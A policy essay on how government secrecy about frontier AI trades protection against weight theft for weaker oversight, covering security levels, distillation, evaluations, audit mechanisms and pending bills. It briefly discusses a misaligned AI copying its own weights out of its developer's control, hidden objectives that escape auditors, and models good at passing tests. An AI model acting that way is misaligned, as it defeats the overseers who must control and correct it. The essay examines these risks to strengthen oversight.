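The theft of a frontier model might be as hard to undo as a coup. Once thieves have copied the weights, the developer cannot switch the copy off, see who is using it or restore any safeguards the thieves remove. Secrecy that prevented such a theft could be worth a considerable loss of oversight.

### The case for secrecy

Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written extensively about the harm secrecy does, makes one of the best arguments for it. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* argues that the government should treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff with clearances would handle them in data centres that the government audits, while low-risk models would stay unregulated. Arnold thinks AI companies resemble private nuclear facilities more than drug companies,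 because foreign intelligence services target them and no company can defend itself against a state alone.

Secrecy could protect several things:

- **Model weights.** RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* why thieves would want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.
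- **Training methods.** Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report. A rival with enough chips and engineers could use a stolen method in every model it builds afterwards.
- **Exploits and weapons knowledge.** Attackers can use a working exploit until the defenders fix the flaw.
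- **Test thresholds.** Developers find it harder to game a test when they do not know the passing mark.
- **A country's position in the race.** A rival that learns it is far behind may speed up, or try to sabotage the leader.

Theft of model weights is probably the most serious of these. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using the company's service. If the group had stolen the weights and run them on its own computers, Anthropic could not have monitored their use.

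### Security can reduce the other two dangers

Security controls who can copy or change a model, while secrecy controls who can learn about it. Good security can make misalignment and abuse of power less dangerous.

RAND sorts protection for model weights into five levels. At level 3, more than one person must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and staff frequently check the system against a trusted copy of its configuration. These controls make tampering harder for a foreign spy, and also for an executive who wants to give the model a hidden loyalty. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so copying them out could take a very long time.

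That limit also works against a misaligned AI that tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, where it would be beyond its developer's control. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and leaders what the field should work on. They ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as most important, but their top ten also included provable safeguards against dangerous AI actions such as unauthorised copying. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

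Most of these measures do not require hiding what a model does. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July because the test environment was less isolated than the company believed. Better isolation would have helped even if OpenAI had published every detail of the models' behaviour.

Security staff who report only to the project's leaders may be unable to stop those leaders from exempting themselves from the rules. RAND's own proposals take this risk into account. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting companies to improve their security. The strictest would require defences against foreign states, enforced through inspections, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

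### How well does secrecy keep rivals out?

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Its security level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and level 4 should stop most operations by states. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5.

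The leading companies still seem well short of that. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two unnamed people put both companies at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). In September, researchers from a small Indian firm had used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

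A company at level 3 that kept its safety findings secret might hide them from Congress and American researchers but not from Chinese intelligence. This would weaken oversight and improve security very little. Much the same happened during the Manhattan Project, when Soviet spies obtained information that was kept from Congress.

Few thefts of frontier model weights are publicly known. By 2024, RAND knew of one permanent leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Meta's model leaked after the company gave researchers access, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked after it gave an early customer access. These cases support the argument for secrecy because they show that handing weights to outsiders is risky, but they are weaker evidence against letting an auditor inspect a model on the company's own computers.

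The true number of thefts could be much higher. Many of the national-security experts RAND consulted said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Rivals can also copy a model without stealing secret files. In distillation, they send a model many questions and train their own model on the answers. American security agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were doing this systematically (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) counts six companies and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as their targets. In October, the security firm Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move a model's reasoning into another model. This could make distillation cheaper (Townsend,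 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

Classifying research would not stop distillation. To stop it, a company has to catch the customers who are doing it or keep its best model internal. Keeping the model internal would probably work, but it would leave outside researchers with a weaker model to study.

Chinese developers have not caught up completely. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the British and American tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. When testers asked it to exploit 41 flaws in a browser component, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the flaws. Secrecy about weights and methods may therefore still delay Chinese developers for some time.

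The existence of a capability is harder to hide. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September China's top intelligence official, Chen Yixin, wrote that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen could have learned this from the news, so his article is not evidence of spying. But if a government now refused to say, in general terms, that these models are good at hacking, it would be keeping that mainly from its own citizens.

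### What tighter secrecy does to a project

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. An important idea may be simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party, so a company that wants to protect its methods has to restrict what people say and whom they meet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe five levels of protection for methods. At level 4, the company reviews what staff publish, restricts their foreign travel and makes them report relationships. At level 5, staff cannot work remotely and may have to live on site.

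The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing a project so that each person knows only part of it. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This would limit what both spies and safety researchers could learn. Someone investigating whether a model is deceptive may need to compare its training data with its activity logs, which could be in different compartments. The workers who stored uranium dangerously at Oak Ridge had been kept ignorant by a similar rule.

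The 20 experts in the RAND study mostly agreed that strong measures would improve security and be costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the cost. Protection against whistleblowing disputes costs much less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among the basic measures at level 2, so a company can protect its methods and still hear from worried staff.

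Many methods also lose their value quickly, some within weeks, as rivals discover them or find something better, though others stay valuable for years. American classification normally lasts ten years, which would be far too long for most AI methods if progress continues at its present speed.

### What could the public verify about Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant most experts could not check the claim.

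In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought Mythos "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, a podcast host whose organisation had made a video about the danger, gave a 50% chance that people had exaggerated it.

Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would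 succeed against a well-defended one.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence. Anthropic was right about Mythos's ability to exploit known flaws. Results from about 15 sets of tests put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Some critics had thought it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they relied on scores from an early version, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

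Epoch AI could not tell how large the advance in finding new flaws was. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the increase might partly reflect people searching harder. The startup AISLE found that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

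A fair test would give Mythos and an older model the same code and the same budget, then count the real flaws each found. Anthropic or the British institute could publish the totals without releasing the model or describing the flaws.

The uncertainty mattered because this kind of hacking ability reportedly prompted the Commerce Department's June letter. The public could check part of the reason for a major government decision only because testers had published their scores. Those scores do not seem to have helped attackers.

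### Would a single project be more secure?

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their most advanced AI work into one government-backed project, partly to make it more secure. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find that the effect on security is unclear.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money and probably the government's best protection, so its weights would be harder to steal. But they would be more valuable, so foreign states might attack earlier and try harder. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would be more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying.

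The case for one project is stronger than this suggests if all the companies have similar models, because a thief needs to rob only the least secure. Suppose each of four companies has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A single project would be safer even if its chance of theft were 30%. More companies also means more employees who might leak secrets or be spies.

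The government could reduce this advantage by requiring every company to meet the same high standard. Companies with a lot of money at stake might manage it, although they would probably need government help to reach the highest levels.

Hadshar and Davidson are very uncertain, but their best guess is that a single project would be bad overall, because it would concentrate power and leave no Western rival able to expose a hidden loyalty. A critic could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project if the spread of stolen models seemed likely enough to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this risk is larger than the risk from concentrated power, but they have not modelled it.

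### A break-even calculation

As an example with invented numbers, suppose secrecy cuts the chance of a harmful theft from 20% to 12%, but raises the chance of harmful, undetected misalignment from 3% to 5% and the chance of unchecked abuse of power from 2% to 4%.

Let T, M and P be the harm done by theft, misalignment and abuse of power. Secrecy reduces the total expected harm if:

0.08 × T > 0.02 × M + 0.02 × P

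Dividing by 0.02 gives M + P < 4T. If misalignment and abuse of power are equally harmful, the benefits of secrecy outweigh its harms only if each is less than twice as bad as theft.

The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Assumption | Fall in theft | Rise in misalignment | Rise in abuse of power | Secrecy pays if each harm is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 points | 2 points | 2 points | 2 times as bad as theft |
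| Rivals copy the model by distillation anyway | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points | 0.5 times |
| One central project attracts more attacks and has no rivals to check it | 3 points | 2 points | 4 points | 0.5 times |
| Security also prevents some tampering | 8 points | 2 points | 1 point | 2.7 times |
| Auditors keep most of their access | 8 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 8 times |

People will also disagree about how bad each harm is. Arnold fears that China could use stolen AI to gain a monopoly on global power, so he might consider theft as bad as anything else in the table. Someone who expects a stolen model to give China only a few months' advantage would think a permanent loss of control to a misaligned AI was far more than twice as bad. But many undetected failures would do only limited damage, which lowers the average harm from misalignment.

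The calculation adds the harms separately, so its result doesn't depend on whether misalignment and abuse of power happen together. Having both at once may be worse than the sum of the two, because people who could recover from one might not recover from both. Suppose the combination adds harm equal to that of one theft. Without secrecy, if the two are independent, they occur together 0.06% of the time (3% × 2%). If secrecy acts as a common cause and raises that probability to 2%, the break-even point falls from 2 to about 1.5.

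### Different secrets give different answers

The example so far treats secrecy as a single choice, but a government can keep weights secret and publish test results. The next table divides the original effects among the three kinds of secret. This division, also invented, assumes that hiding technical content prevents most of the thefts and that hiding findings and decisions causes most of the damage to oversight.

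| What the government hides | Fall in theft | Rise in misalignment | Rise in abuse of power | Secrecy pays if each harm is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical content | 7 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 7 times as bad as theft |
| Findings about behaviour | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.3 times |
| Rules and decisions | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.3 times |

On these numbers, a government that hid only the technical content would keep seven of the eight points of protection against theft and avoid three quarters of the added risk from misalignment and abuse. Hiding everything looks acceptable in the original example only because the benefit of protecting weights and exploits makes up for the harm from hiding the rest.

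The assumption about findings would have to be badly wrong to change this. Hiding the findings would have to cut theft by three points, six times as much as the table assumes, just to reach the original break-even point of 2. Hiding a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards might do that, but hiding a failure rate alone is unlikely to.

The exact passing mark for a test is the one important exception among the rules. Suppose hiding it stopped some developers from getting dangerous models past the review, and that this prevented as much harm as cutting theft by another point. The break-even point for rules would then rise from 0.3 to 1. But officials could hide the mark and still publish the other rules and their decisions.

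## Can oversight work without making everything public?

If officials publish their rules and decisions but keep model weights and exploits secret, someone independent still has to check the secret part. Governments have tried this for nuclear weapons and surveillance, with mixed results, and several people have proposed ways to do it for AI.

### Published thresholds with classified tests

For decades, American export controls have combined public thresholds with secret methods. A company can look up the encryption strength or chip performance above which it needs a licence, but the government's methods of assessing the technology stay classified. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) wants the review of frontier models to work the same way. Officials would keep the detailed tests secret, but they would name the abilities that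 trigger a review and publish a simple measure, such as the computing power used in training, so that developers could predict whether a model would be covered.

De Mooy also sets out five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the government has published |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The kinds of ability, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA Director decides | That the threshold concerns hacking and is classified |
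| How long can a review last? | A maximum, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific law | "Up to 30 days", with no rule for what happens at the end |
| Who gets early access? | Criteria for choosing | No criteria, though about 100 organisations had access by August |
| How can a developer object? | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority | No appeal process |
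| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics, and prompt notice of any restriction with the reason for it | No commitment to report anything |

Every review would have to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing to report, the review could lapse until Congress renewed it.

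These rules would restore public accountability, because outsiders could tell a slow review from a refusal or favourable treatment. They would not help outside testers or employees trying to raise a warning. The time limit could also backfire. Until Congress gives the government clear power to hold models back, a deadline would protect companies more than the public. If government testers found signs of deception on day 29, they would need legal authority to hold the model back. It is doubtful that they have it, since the executive order disclaims any licensing power and the export-control letter to Anthropic relied on a strained reading of the law.

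Companies also design products around published thresholds. In October 2022 the Commerce Department published the chip performance above which exports to China needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip with slower connections that fell just below the limit, and Commerce took a year to tighten the rule. De Mooy expects similar behaviour with AI. A developer can keep a training run just under a computing threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with extra training that takes little computing power. So the published number should be only a first filter, backed by tests of what the model can do and the power to update the criteria.

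De Mooy also notes that the review covers one model at a time, while some dangers come from many AI agents working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Publishing the thresholds would not close this gap.

### Research centres as assessors

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA Director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, which universities and nonprofits run for the government, include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Both already have secure buildings and cybersecurity experience. The agencies would still make the final decision.

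The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A small water company might then qualify even if it is not already a customer of a frontier developer.

Research centres would partly fix the lack of independence in outside testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI now rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on the developers. However, the department buys AI models and includes the NSA.

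JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, shows that such advice can be valuable but depends on a government agency being willing to sponsor it. In 2006 JASON reviewed classified research on the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons and agreed that most would last at least 100 years, about twice as long as earlier estimates. An unclassified summary gave Congress a reason to doubt plans for a large new factory. In 2019 the Defense Department ended the contract under which MITRE, one of the organisations the Federation suggests, managed JASON. The group survived because the agency that maintains nuclear weapons took over as its sponsor.

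### Testing a model without seeing its weights

A company may refuse an audit because it fears losing its weights, and an agency may refuse to share its tests because they contain exploits. A secure enclave, a sealed area inside a computer chip, can protect both:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a testing program, and both inspect it.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a statement identifying exactly what is running.
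3. The company sends in its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in encrypted test questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program releases the agreed result, such as a score, and nothing else.

The NSA could use this to test a model without holding the model's weights or showing the developer the agency's classified tasks. The nonprofit OpenMined ran an early pilot with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and harmless biology questions.

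Enclaves are weaker when the computer's owner is the one under suspicion. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from several kinds of enclave with equipment costing less than $1,000, but they needed physical access to the server. A dishonest developer would have that access, so the auditor might prefer a computer in a neutral building.

Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, does not require trusting the hardware. The developer publishes a kind of fingerprint of the weights, then proves mathematically that the model with that fingerprint produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. An auditor could use this to check that a company had released the same model it submitted for testing. The proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

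Neither method can distinguish an honest model from one that is good at passing tests. The teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 experiment could explore the model's weights and training data freely. An enclave could also let an auditor study the model's internal activity, but the company would have to approve each new program, which makes it harder to follow a hunch. These methods therefore suit well-defined questions about hacking ability better than an open-ended search for misalignment. They also let the company or agency keep the result secret.

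### Safety boards and inspectors general

Until the late 1980s, the Energy Department largely supervised the safety of its own nuclear weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members and a technical staff with clearances. The board places inspectors at the main sites and can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it does not cover the Navy's reactors.

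The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant, so its influence comes mostly from publicity. It publishes its recommendations except for classified details, and the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject each one. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake and fire in the plutonium building at Los Alamos could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the Energy Department's guideline dose. The department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened the building.

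The board has also acted on a whistleblower's concerns. In 2010 a contractor removed the engineer Walter Tamosaitis from a nuclear waste plant at Hanford after he raised technical concerns. He wrote to the board, which investigated and reported in 2011 that managers were discouraging dissent. The department later halted work on parts of the plant because of unresolved technical problems. Most of that work was unclassified, so the board could publish more than an AI oversight board might be able to.

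A similar board for AI could repair outside testing, give employees a place to report classified concerns, and tell the public when officials had rejected its advice. Most researchers would still be unable to check the evidence, and the board would find an AI system's hidden goals harder to assess than earthquake damage.

Some inspectors general have also changed secret programmes. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had sent telephone companies more than 700 letters demanding records, often citing emergencies that did not exist. The FBI banned the practice. A law had required the review, and the inspector general published most of the findings. But the Secretary of Defense can stop that department's inspector general from investigating certain national-security matters. The Secretary must tell Congress when this happens, but does not have to tell the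 public.

### Advocates in secret courts

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court heard only from the government when it approved the telephone-records programme. In 2015 Congress required the court to keep a list of at least five outside experts who could argue before it, and to appoint one, in most circumstances, when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The experts must be eligible for security clearances.

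These advocates have won at least one important case. In 2018 they argued that the FBI was not properly documenting its searches for Americans in a database of foreigners' communications. The judge largely agreed. The government lost its appeal in 2019, and the FBI had to record which searches concerned Americans. This requirement did not guarantee that the FBI would search the database properly, and the court later described more than 278,000 improper searches.

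An advocate can take part only when a judge asks for one, and cannot appeal independently. In 2016 and 2017, the court four times approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and no advocate took part. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the government's applications.

The frontier review has no judge, so Congress would have to create a decision-maker for an advocate to persuade. An advocate with a security clearance might then argue that officials had no good reason to restrict a model, or that a model they wanted to approve was too dangerous. Either argument would strengthen public accountability, provided the outcome became public.

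Secret courts offer a useful precedent for publishing some information about classified oversight. Just Security explains that officials must review the surveillance court's significant opinions for declassification and release as much of them as practicable. The published versions often describe how a programme works and which rules the agency broke. Intelligence officials also publish yearly statistics on surveillance. If they can publish figures on spying on named targets, they can probably publish how many AI models they reviewed and how many they delayed.

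### Kokotajlo's proposals

Most of these designs rely on a few trusted people. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to tell far more people about their AI without releasing the weights. He asks chief executives to promise not to build AGI in secret, and companies or governments to adopt three rules that would make such a promise hard to break:

- Once a company's AI reaches a certain score on agreed tests, the company publishes the best internal results on every important measure of capability.
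- At least 10,000 outside researchers can use every model that the company uses internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for flaws and study alignment.
- The company publishes a "safety case", a written argument that it is not endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. Anyone can comment, and employees can criticise it online without asking permission.

Congress and auditors would learn very little about misalignment from the scores, but they would learn that a more capable model exists. An auditor at the lowest AI Assurance Level can easily miss such a model. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would also learn things sooner, but he thinks officials and company leaders will exaggerate this downside. The arguments in a safety case, for example, would not help China build AI faster.

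Ten thousand researchers would greatly expand the capacity for outside testing and publication, but they would have roughly the same access as the one team that failed to find the hidden objective in Anthropic's experiment. They might still do better than that team because there are more of them, or because the flaws in a real model are easier to trigger. The monitoring needed to prevent misuse might also slow legitimate research.

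Anthropic's risk report is already close to a safety case. METR's reviews of it suggest that a published safety case would work better if an auditor could also see the private evidence.

Kokotajlo's rule about employees is the easiest of these to adopt, and it would help whistleblowers most. It would need an exception for secrets such as weights and exploits, and a company or agency could stretch that exception to cover criticism.

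### When an agency shuts its overseers out

Cleared overseers depend on the agency they oversee for information, and they usually cannot tell the public what they have seen. An agency that dislikes their questions can stop cooperating.

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting its safety board's access to some documents, staff and facilities. The board protested at public hearings, and in December 2019 Congress strengthened its legal right to access. The board won because it could complain openly and legislators were willing to act, but it took about a year and a half. The board had also faced a threat from inside in 2017, when its own chairman privately proposed abolishing it.

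Even a powerful congressional committee can have this problem. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's torture of detainees. Its staff had to read more than six million pages on computers in a building the CIA provided. The CIA removed hundreds of documents from the system in 2010, and in 2014 some of its officers improperly searched the staff's files. The committee still published a long summary that December, after months of argument over what to black out. In 2015 Congress restricted government interrogators to the methods in an Army manual, which made a 2009 presidential ban on other methods harder to reverse.

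A President can also remove the overseers. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the body that had examined the telephone-records programme. That left one member, too few to conduct formal business. A board for frontier AI could lose its quorum the same way if the President could dismiss its members at will.

Overseers may also grow too close to the people they inspect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why its examiners had missed so much. He found that they deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, later said the Fed had fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without settling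 whose account was true. Examiners at an AI company might be more tempted to defer to it, because the company could offer them much better-paid jobs.

Overseers who got their way could usually either publish at least part of a disagreement, as the nuclear safety board and the Senate committee did, or withhold approval, as the surveillance court could for a programme that the FBI wanted to continue. Secret advice to an official who is free to ignore it has much less force. The law could give an AI auditor some of those overseers' leverage simply by letting the auditor announce that an agency had refused access, without describing the material.

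### Where legislation stands

For now, the United States relies mainly on promises. On September 29, AI companies joined a White House accord that commits them to independent external audits. Steinbock (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Earlier that month, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies had asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

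By August, Congress had two bills that would address parts of the secrecy problem. De Mooy writes that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. These notifications would help legislators who now learn of incidents from the press, but the public might still not be told.

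Stronger proposals followed in the autumn. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious frontier AI bills as of December 4, and neither of the August bills is among them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document from November with no named author, covers similar topics.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | What the government could do |
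|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse to license a model for release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding safety standards |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Federal examiners inside the companies | Set hazard levels with required safeguards, and penalise companies that hide serious risks |

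The November framework would fix one flaw in the present review, because its hazard levels would cover loss of control as well as hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The government would publish the levels within six months, much as it already publishes safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Military contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents to the government. But the framework does not call for publishing the examiners' findings, so it would do more to improve outside testing than public accountability.

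The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that companies use only internally, with evaluators testing them before deployment. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. A regulator within the Commerce Department may not be independent, because the White House informally oversees the department's AI testing centre.

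Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

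Britain has similar gaps. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists among the problems to fix the lack of a legal power to access models, of independent checks on safety claims and of protection for whistleblowers. A British law might not preserve the British institute's access to American models. Conner points out that nobody outside the American review can tell whether its framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

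*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will gain the power to subpoena witnesses and documents on January 3. A committee could use that power to demand the seven-page framework without a new law. The administration could refuse and fight the subpoena in court. When the House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, he did not testify until June 2021.
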